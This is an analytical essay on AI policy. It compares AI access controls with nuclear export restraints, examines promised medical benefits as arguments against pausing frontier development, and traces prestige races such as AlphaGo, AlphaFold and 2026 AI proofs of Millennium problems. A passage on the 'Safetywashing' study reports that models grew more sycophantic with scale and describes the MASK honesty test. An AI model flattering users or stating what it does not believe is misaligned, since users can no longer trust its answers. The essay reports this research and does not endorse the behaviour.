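In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) disputes the common belief that nuclear power leads to nuclear weapons. He recorded whether each country had a power reactor in each year from 1954 to 2000, and whether it then began to pursue a bomb. Countries with a working reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25% for the rest. When he also counted reactors under construction, the result reversed: the chance was 0.51% for countries with a reactor working or under construction and 0.20% for those with neither.

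Countries that build reactors tend to be richer and more industrial, which could explain the second result. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, six of which controlled for wealth and industry or for political conditions such as rivalries and alliances. Miller found no statistically significant link between reactors and weapons programmes in any of them, and seven pointed towards fewer programmes. Among the models that controlled for wealth and industry, the one most favourable to the old belief showed that having a reactor finished or under construction raised the odds of a weapons programme by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by more than seven.

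Miller's percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in the whole period, four of them in countries that had a reactor or were building one. With so few cases, his analysis could easily miss a moderate effect, as he accepts. A single country can also change the result. One model showed a borderline link before he controlled for wealth and industry, but the link disappeared when he left out Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began.

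Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Those countries could gain knowledge from the agreements without acquiring a large, visible industry that others could watch.

Miller thinks the nuclear power industry restrains governments. A country with power reactors buys equipment abroad, accepts inspections and has facilities that foreign spies can monitor, so a secret weapons programme is easier to detect. It also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. He thinks these restraints exist largely because people feared that nuclear power would spread the bomb and took precautions.

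Closed AI models have some of the same restraints. A customer of Mythos depends on Anthropic as a reactor operator depends on its fuel supplier, and Anthropic can monitor how the customer uses the model and cut off access. Staged access may therefore be safer than Fuhrmann's results suggest.

The comparison with nuclear exports fails for open-weight models. NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation* explains that the United States needs a formal agreement before its most significant nuclear exports and then has to authorise each transfer separately. Anyone can copy an open-weight model without permission, and no inspector can count the copies. Potential attackers also include criminal gangs, which, unlike governments, have no power stations they could lose. A government needs years to build a bomb, while an attacker with a capable model may need only days to exploit a flaw.

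Another difference between AI and nuclear power favours AI. A hospital that uses AI to find a flaw and then installs the patch leaves attackers with one fewer way in, whereas building a reactor for electricity doesn't take away a neighbour's means of making a bomb.

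## Promised benefits as a political argument for faster frontier development

When a tool that finds security flaws protects a hospital network, its developer can cite that success while legislators consider limits on the next model. The success story speeds up frontier development only if it persuades someone, whereas money and skills from deployment can contribute even if nobody mentions them.

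Proponents usually point to a useful application, claim that more capable models will lead to more like it, add that people will die if those models are delayed, and conclude that governments shouldn't pause or restrict frontier development.

### From a useful application to a case against pausing

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded Google Brain, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on Twitter, according to Fast Company's *Why pausing AI development is a bad idea*. He said he was seeing many new applications in education, healthcare and food, and added, "Improving GPT-4 will help." The pause wouldn't have stopped anyone from building applications on GPT-4, so his case depends on the added benefits of a better model, and he didn't say how large those would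 be.

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* supports the second step at much greater length. It starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are tools or techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing. Amodei thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented, creative scientists. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many discoveries came years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He concludes that an AI that could do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and telling people or robots to run them, might deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in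 5 to 10 years.

Amodei cites the protein predictor AlphaFold as a "proof of principle", though he admits that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. AlphaFold beat decades of physics modelling at one well-defined problem. His forecast requires a general model that can pick the right problems and invent new methods, and AlphaFold's success is fairly weak evidence that a model could do this.

Critics of the third step call it the "invisible graveyard", after the people whom faster AI might have saved. The argument is that if AI can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is letting people die. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, Tristan Harris says the promise is powerful because cancer kills almost 10 million people a year and nearly every listener knows somebody who died of it. The Center says his guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, thinks companies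 are using a false promise to justify a dangerous race. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, which prompted Buterin's essay on defensive technology, called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

The think tank IFP makes a more careful version of the argument in *Preparing for Launch*. Fist, Burga and Hwang criticize many proposals for reducing AI risk, such as the 2023 call for a pause, for not taking seriously what is lost when progress stalls. They cite a list by the global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen of medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and for tuberculosis in adults, that people could build but probably won't have within five years. Together, these technologies would save around 3.6 million lives a year.

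The fourth step appears in many forms. City Journal's *Should We Pause AI?* (2023) raised the concern that dire warnings could halt a technology with "immense potential for improving our lives". During the 2026 debate about slowing down, Messer's *The death of humanity* dismissed the fear of extinction and promised "the most magical age in human history". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026).

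Someone can accept the first three steps without accepting the fourth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but argues for slowing frontier development.

### What a year's delay costs

Delay harms people, even though nobody can name them in advance. Those who die while a treatment is still in development lose as much as those who die in an accident. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in about nine months, which was extraordinarily fast, but Amodei thinks two months was arguably possible.

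Some simple arithmetic shows how large these losses are compared with the risk of human extinction. Suppose a delay postpones a benefit that would save *L* lives a year by *t* years, and lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by *r*. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the delay saves lives on balance if

*r* × 8.2 billion > *L* × *t*.

| Benefit that a one-year delay postpones | Lives a year | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify the delay |
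|---|---|---|
| The technologies on Trefethen's list | 3.6 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| An end to cancer deaths | 10 million | 0.12 percentage points |
| An end to all deaths | 60 million | 0.73 percentage points |

Even if AI were about to abolish death, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by more than seven points. So people who agree about the value of cures can still disagree about a pause if they differ on how long it would last or how much risk it would remove.

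Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. At 10%, a year's delay would be justified if it removed about a fourteenth of the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on safety research. Many supporters of faster AI think the risk is very low. Some also doubt that waiting would reduce it, because aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer mostly through use, and a pause would interrupt that kind of learning.

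The formula leaves out illness and poverty, which would strengthen the case for speed. It also leaves out future generations, and many people think including them would strengthen the case for caution far more. The formula also assumes that the delay will end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a very long stop unlikely because people won't forget a technology this useful. She compares the worry that a stop would never end to someone on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. This seems right about a deliberate stop. But Fist and colleagues complain that useful drugs already spend years in approval, so a technology can be delayed for a long time without anybody deciding to give it up.

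The same arithmetic applies to policies that speed up the frontier, such as the national hospital programme that might bring it forward by about 25 days. If everything on Trefethen's list also came 25 days sooner, that would save nearly 250,000 lives. A one-in-33,000 increase in extinction risk would cancel that gain. But vaccines would come 25 days sooner only if their development was held up by the lack of a frontier model.

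### When a benefit is cover

A benefit is cover for building more capable frontier models sooner when someone cites it as a reason to do so, even though the benefit doesn't require faster development. A benefit requires faster development if it would otherwise arrive noticeably later or never.

This definition doesn't depend on motives. Someone who sincerely believes that faster frontier development will protect hospital patients is still using them as cover if existing models could protect them just as soon. If a cure does depend on the next model, an executive who cites it cynically isn't using it as cover.

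Applying the definition means asking whether the benefit still requires the next frontier model, a specialised model, or only wider use of existing ones. If it requires several things, the last to be ready sets the date. Suppose a treatment needs a model that will be ready in 2029 and clinical facilities that will be ready in 2031. Having the model in 2028 would save no lives, because the treatment still couldn't start until 2031. Having the facilities in 2030 would bring it a year sooner. If the facilities would be ready by 2027, the model would set the date, and speeding it up would save lives.

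| Promised benefit | What it is mostly waiting for | Is it cover for a faster frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing known flaws in hospital software | Wider use, staff time and suppliers' patches | Yes |
| Finding flaws that today's models miss | The next frontier model | No |
| New antibiotics | A specialised model and the data to train it | Largely |
| Vaccines for malaria and adult tuberculosis | Funding, trials and approval | Largely |
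| Cures for most major diseases within ten years | A far more capable general model, if Amodei is right | No, if he is right |
| Faster improvements to paid chatbots | The next frontier model | No |

Whether improving software security requires a stronger model depends on what is promised. Maintainers are already far behind on patching the flaws that Anthropic has reported, so a model that is better at finding flaws would mostly add to the backlog. But finding flaws that earlier searches missed, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox, does require a stronger model.

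One of the proposals that Fist and colleagues introduce is a large database of peptides, or short chains of amino acids, to train an equivalent of AlphaFold for antibiotics. A frontier developer can't produce these data just by training a bigger language model, because somebody has to measure the peptides in a laboratory. A general model might still help plan the measurements, so the frontier is somewhat relevant.

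Much the same applies to the vaccines. Fist and colleagues blame weak commercial incentives, inaccessible data and slow institutions for much of the delay in this kind of research, and call for targeted public projects. They also point out that *Machines of Loving Grace* doesn't explain how to obtain benefits that markets won't pay for. Their argument about the harm from delay therefore supports selective acceleration more strongly than it supports faster frontier development.

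Cures for most diseases are the hardest benefit to get without advancing the frontier. A protein predictor speeds up one part of medical research, while a general agent might speed up nearly all of it, including manufacturing and trials. The same general ability makes such an agent dangerous. On this view, holding back the frontier and allowing only safe applications would miss most of what AI could do for health.

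80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* argues nearly the opposite. If companies stopped building more powerful systems tomorrow, it says, people could keep using today's, and these alone "could still transform science, medicine, and the economy". Neither side has measured how much medical progress today's models would produce with several more years of use. Amodei lists slow experiments, poor data and clinical trials as limits on what intelligence can achieve, so there is plenty to improve before more capable models arrive, though he expects powerful AI to find ways around some of these limits eventually.

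The chatbot case comes from a September 2026 lawsuit. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four customers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, which the customers said would delay improvements to their subscriptions. Those improvements do require new models, whether or not the suit has merit, so they aren't a pretext for faster development. They are also worth much less than a cure for cancer. The test only shows whether a benefit belongs in the argument, and someone still has to weigh that benefit against the risk.

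Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also distinguished using AI from racing to improve it, although he opposed a coordinated slowdown. He proposed that companies use most of their computing power for products that serve people instead of for "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). A company that did this could deliver many of the benefits while putting less into frontier development, though revenue from those products could still pay for research later.

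### Safety scores that rise with capability

Companies can also cite safety as a reason to build more capable models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. In *Safetywashing*, they tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability.

They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks that best separates the models. This score explained about 71% of the variation in the models' results on those benchmarks. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on that safety benchmark.

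| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Expert science questions, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
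| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first five safety benchmarks in the table therefore measured little that a general exam wouldn't have. A developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model, then announce that the model was safer. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported one such result as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included those questions only for comparison.

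An improvement can be useful even when the correlation is high. A hospital benefits when a larger model makes fewer factual mistakes, but ordinary scaling would have produced that improvement anyway, so it isn't evidence that the developer did any extra safety work. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one. The sycophancy result is more worrying because it suggests that ordinary scaling was making sycophancy worse in the models of the time.

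The study covered models from 2024 and earlier, so its percentages may not apply to current ones. AI companies later advertised GPQA scores as evidence of scientific reasoning, which fits the study's findings well. In 2025, some of the same researchers released MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models answered more factual questions correctly but weren't more honest, which suggests that safety tests can measure something other than capability.

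### Whether the argument changes laws or opinions

There is little direct evidence that promised benefits have changed votes or laws. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI opportunity, not AI risk, was driving many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. He is well placed to know, but this is one executive's impression, and "opportunity" can mean economic growth or military strength as well as cures for disease.

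The promise of cures doesn't seem to have been the main reason politicians rejected a slowdown in September 2026. The Week reports that Donald Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson appealed to competition with China. Vice President JD Vance argued that companies afraid of what they were building could simply stop. Smaller AI companies complained that a freeze would protect the market leaders, according to WKAR. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* based its case mainly on the failure of treaties to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Short news reports may leave out what these people said about medicine, but a decisive argument would probably have been more prominent.

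A visible danger seems to have influenced policy more clearly than promised benefits have. According to the Free Beacon, Trump moved during the summer from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of frontier models because of their implications for cybersecurity.

Elections provide even less evidence. Zvi noted in *AI #174* that Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, lost his race for Congress by 4% in June 2026. A narrow defeat can have many causes, and the margin doesn't show that voters wanted faster AI or the cures that might come with it.

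Opinion polls suggest that the promised benefits haven't persuaded most people to support faster AI development. Two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours, which doesn't name the poll. The share might have been higher if companies had never talked about curing cancer. An experiment could test this by showing a random half of respondents a message about cures and then asking everyone about a pause.

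People can also want the benefits of AI and still oppose the speed of its development. Emma Pierson learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that gave her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers, and she hoped to use AI to detect the disease. In 2026 she published an essay in The Atlantic titled *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*.

### Sincere promises and careful regulation

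Critics often treat promises of cures as marketing, but companies can profit from warnings too. Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* describes the essay as partly a pitch to investors. If hopeful and frightening statements both help a company raise money, profiting from one of them is weak evidence of whether its leaders mean it. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Amodei is mostly honest because Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it.

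Supporters of faster development may be both sincere and correct. If powerful AI would end most disease within a decade of its arrival, and if slowing down would do little for safety, then delay would make sick people wait longer for cures with little benefit in return.

The same benefits can help build support for regulation. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes the risks as the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future, which gives people who hope for cures a reason to want the risks under control. Even Ng, while rejecting the pause in 2023, said that rules on transparency and auditing would do more for safety. Fist and colleagues point to the CHIPS and Science Act, an American law that won support from both people worried about the chip supply and advocates of basic science. They recommend combining science and security in the same way for AI,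 so that a legislator who cares mainly about new medicines also has a reason to vote for stronger defences.

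## Scientific prestige projects and competition at the frontier

Companies promise cures mainly to voters, legislators and investors. A finished scientific result also reaches rival developers, who can judge better than most people what it implies about the model behind it.

A scientific success can show an ability that ordinary benchmarks miss. A model may have seen a benchmark's answers in training, whereas an unsolved problem has no known answer to leak. Benchmarks also can't distinguish between good models once they all score near 100%. A scientific success also helps a company recruit scientists and raise money, and rivals that do nothing may seem to have fallen behind.

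All of this is plausible, but it doesn't show that a particular success sped up anyone's work. The best evidence is a rival's own explanation of why it acted, or a record from the time that gives the reason. A rival that does something similar a month later may have been planning it for a year.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in Wuzhen, China. The result in Seoul was hard to dispute because professionals commented on the games live and DeepMind had already described its method in *Nature*. The main multi-computer version in that paper ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, which is very little hardware by today's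 standards.

Two months after the Wuzhen match, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. The New York Times had reported in 2017 that two professors who advised the Chinese government made the same comparison.

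Advisers are well placed to know, so this is some evidence of a response. Lee's account is weaker evidence, since he ran a fund that invested in Chinese AI companies and stood to gain from excitement about them. The Chinese government had named AI as a priority in July 2015, eight months before the Seoul match. In May 2016 several ministries issued a three-year AI plan, which officials are unlikely to have drafted from scratch in the two months after the match. The White House published its own AI research strategy that October, which gave Beijing another reason to write one. AlphaGo probably drew senior leaders' attention to a policy already under way. It may have increased the funding or brought the policy forward, but nobody has shown by how much.

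The response from other companies is easier to establish. In 2018 Facebook researchers released ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of DeepMind's later method, trained on 2,000 graphics chips. They said explicitly that they were reproducing DeepMind's work. But the result was another Go program, which did little to improve general models.

### AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize

DeepMind's protein predictor, AlphaFold, had an unusually good independent test. Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Laboratories have already worked out these shapes but not yet published them. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of the other teams. DeepMind trained the final version on 128 of Google's TPU cores for about eleven days, although the experiments that led to it must have used much more computing.

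In October 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins. Baker's group had built RoseTTAFold, a rival predictor and one of the clearest documented responses to AlphaFold. The group wrote in its 2021 paper that it had explored ideas related to those DeepMind had presented at the contest. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code, several academic and commercial teams built their own versions within months.

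All these rivals built protein tools. Evidence that anyone responded to the prize itself is harder to find. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, raised $600 million five months after the prize, but it had already signed large deals with drug makers and might have raised the money anyway. The prize may also have helped Google recruit people to work on Gemini, its general model, because the same organisation builds AlphaFold and Gemini, but nobody has measured that effect.

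### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a bid for scientific prestige that did not begin with a scientific success. In an executive order of 24 November 2025, Donald Trump told the US Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The order opens by describing a race for dominance in AI and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It gave the department 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

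When the programme launched, it had no scientific results for outsiders to verify. The order contained no new money, though the department announced more than $320 million of related investments in December. That month, 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed agreements to take part, so the programme connects government science directly to frontier AI companies.

Many people who wanted more AI for science already described AI development as a race. Fist and colleagues argued that if the United States lost its lead, no other strong democracy could take over. They noted that American private investment in AI was more than ten times that of any other country. Someone who accepts this argument will want American science to advance quickly and American AI companies to stay ahead, and a programme like Genesis can easily serve both aims.

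Rivals had their own reasons to launch AI programmes for science. China's "AI Plus" policy, which listed science first among its fields, came out in August 2025, three months before Genesis, and the European Union launched a pilot programme for AI in science a few weeks before Genesis. Neither can have been a response to it, and the public record contains no clear case of a government launching a programme because of Genesis.

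### A rumour starts a race to solve Navier–Stokes

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are much better evidence. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, called such problems "lighthouses" that attract scientists' efforts (Metz 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*). They attract AI companies for much the same reason.

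One of the seven concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. By 22 August, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had a computer-checked proof that this can happen in a simpler set of equations for fluids without friction. Alpöge did this work in a personal capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

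On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the rumour and its newest model's performance inspired it to try all the open Millennium problems. The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge, whom it concerned, had not solved any of the problems.

OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on different versions of each problem. About 100 agents took 50 hours to settle a frictionless case, and the company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. Its staff used another AI tool to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite. They had written about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models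 produce. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

Buckmaster and Alpöge then hurried as well. Word of their progress had leaked to OpenAI, so they published three papers just before midnight on 7 September instead of finishing a cleaner version. Buckmaster apologised that one of them was "AI slop". OpenAI announced its own proof the next morning.

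The people involved explained both responses, but it is less clear that either one sped up frontier AI development. OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, before it heard the rumour, and nothing in its account suggests that it trained faster as a result. The rivalry mostly changed what an existing model worked on and when people published.

### From Navier–Stokes to the Riemann hypothesis

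Competition for prestige had already led to exaggeration. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, when it had only found existing solutions in papers. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

By autumn 2026 the companies often supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the final statement in the code matches the famous problem.

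| Date in 2026 | Company | Result | How far others had checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI | Infinite speed in Navier–Stokes | Lean accepted it, but nobody seemed to have read it all closely that month |
| 6 October | OpenAI | Hundreds of papers, including one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians were studying the quasi-Riemann proof |
| 20 November | Anthropic | Riemann hypothesis | Several independent programs accepted it within a day |
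| Early December | Google DeepMind | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Outsiders couldn't run the check |

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Mathlib Initiative, which uses Lean to formalise mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean both certified the proof a day later. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance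 before it considers a prize.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered all of it, and one expert says in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Lean code was the only reason to take Alpöge's note seriously. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, citing The Washington Post, reports that when the original proof came out, it was unclear how much computing power had gone into it.

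There is only limited evidence that the November proof was Anthropic's answer to OpenAI. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins on 6 October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). OpenAI announced its quasi-Riemann result, a stepping stone to the full hypothesis, the same day. But Alpöge says he had been planning for the problem since he was a student, and Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt it by August, getting a smaller result on the same subject as a by-product. Alpöge credits earlier work by OpenAI with showing him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall". This documents OpenAI's influence on one mathematician's choice of problem, but it is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's plans for its models.

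The earlier results in 2026 also alternated between the two companies. OpenAI disproved a famous geometry conjecture in May, Anthropic published two results in cryptanalysis in July, and both announced new mathematics in August, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). Two companies with fast-improving models would produce a similar sequence even if they ignored each other, so this pattern doesn't establish that they were racing.

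Google's contribution is the hardest to interpret. Google DeepMind announced its claimed proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture, which predicts how often certain algebraic structures appear in number theory, with Gemini 4 and a system of cooperating agents called Cogentic. Google hadn't released the Lean code, so outsiders couldn't repeat the check, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). The announcement came about two weeks after Alpöge's, which is little time to find and write up such a proof from scratch. His success may have affected when Google published, but that is a guess.

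### Whether the proofs brought in money

The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI's claim had commercial value because the company was preparing to go public. Anthropic's case looks even more suspicious at first, because Alpöge announced his proof one day after Anthropic's shares began trading.

Yet the proof can't have raised the price Anthropic got for those shares, unless investors had heard about it privately. Alpöge says that the proof came together late on Sunday 15 November, four days before the listing, and that he then asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it. He writes that "there was a constraint to respect", which presumably refers to the rules on what a company may say just before it lists. A company that wanted to use the proof to sell shares would have preferred to announce it before the listing. On the morning of the announcement, Anthropic's shares were falling towards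 their $83 listing price. The proof may still help Anthropic raise money later.

### Narrow models and unreleased general ones

Customers can learn little about a developer's next chatbot from an excellent protein predictor. A competitor who wants to match the predictor can build another one, as Baker's group did. The mathematical results came from general models, and OpenAI used one that it described as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its best model on sale. It said it wanted to inform the world about what to expect from upcoming models. The proof was therefore a direct advertisement for OpenAI's frontier models, and a rival who wants to produce such results consistently needs a general model of similar strength.

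The companies' choice of whom to credit makes their mathematical results better advertising. OpenAI has put only its own name on its results since May, while Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine. Google DeepMind still names its researchers.

Like the mathematical results, Anthropic's claim in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system showcased a general model, but it has weaker independent support. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. Outsiders can check a Lean proof without knowing who contributed which ideas, but to judge how much Claude discovered, they need to know what the group told it. No rival is known to have changed its plans because of the enzyme.

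AlphaGo could only play Go, but it impressed people in Beijing as a sign of what AI in general might do. Engineers at rival laboratories can tell a narrow model from a general one more easily than government ministers can. A narrow project therefore gives those laboratories less to compete with, but it can still encourage a government to spend more on AI as a whole.

Solving a famous mathematical problem may also be weaker evidence of general ability than it seems. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks models may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But he notes that such work resembles the optimisation that makes AI models better. Forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, so the proof probably changed many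 people's expectations. Rivals who overestimate what a proof implies may still speed up, just as OpenAI acted on a false rumour.

### Cheap computing, shared results and safer rivalries

Defenders of scientific projects can reply that science uses only a small part of frontier compute, and the Navier–Stokes effort supports this. If "several million dollars" means $5 million, the calculation cost about as much as Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a little over an hour. This excludes the cost of training the model, but OpenAI was training it for many other purposes anyway.

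The low cost of these scientific projects is a good reply to the claim that they fund frontier AI development. It is a weaker reply to the worry about rivalry, because a $5 million demonstration could persuade a competitor to bring forward a $500 million training run. Nobody has documented such a decision in any of these cases.

Defenders also argue that countries and companies can share scientific results, so one can succeed without the others losing. Fist and colleagues cite the Human Genome Project as an example of selective acceleration. Its public data helped prevent broad patents on raw gene sequences. DeepMind likewise gave away more than 200 million predicted protein structures, and anyone can download Alpöge's Lean code. But a shared proof doesn't include the model that found it, so rivals learn that the feat is possible but still have to build a model that can match it.

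Competition can also make scientists less willing to share. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models, among others, and Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but can't rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the central question is whether researchers can safely use these tools on unpublished discoveries. According to Planet Musings' *Proofs and Prompts* (2026), 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October to discuss open-source tools and collaboration with AI companies, among other subjects.

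Competition for scientific prestige might replace more dangerous kinds of competition, but only if it takes people, chips or attention away from them. Two governments competing to cure malaria are certainly better than two competing to build cyber weapons. There was little sign of such a shift in November 2026. While the proofs were appearing, OpenAI released new versions of its Astra and Sol models, and Google's new Gemini Neon was getting strong reviews, thezvi reports. A narrow project has a better chance of diverting effort from the frontier, but a rich company can easily pay for both a protein predictor and a general model.

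A scientific triumph can also alarm people enough that they support limits on AI. Williams reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for decades, compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. OpenAI wrote in its Navier–Stokes announcement that keeping AI under human control may require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". In late November it published figures on how its models' basic training had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the measure to pace progress.

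## Government adoption drives and races between states

Governments can speed up AI adoption far more than any hospital network can. They buy software for millions of employees, decide how quickly power lines get approved, and write the rules that buyers and developers follow. Rival states, however, may see a government's drive to modernise hospitals and factories as preparation for a conflict.

### Three national programmes

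In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which sets non-binding policy goals (McDermott Will & Emery, *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, 2025). Crossan, Franco and colleagues (*America's AI Action Plan*, 2025) describe it as an attempt to propel the whole American industry, including developers, data centres, energy and chips. The plan and three executive orders also called for the federal government to buy and use AI rapidly in all its parts (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment*, 2025).

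The White House wrote in its AI action plan that slow adoption by large organisations held AI back more than any lack of good models, and it named healthcare as an especially slow sector. It wanted every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model to have access to one. For the armed forces, it proposed "aggressive" adoption and a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025).

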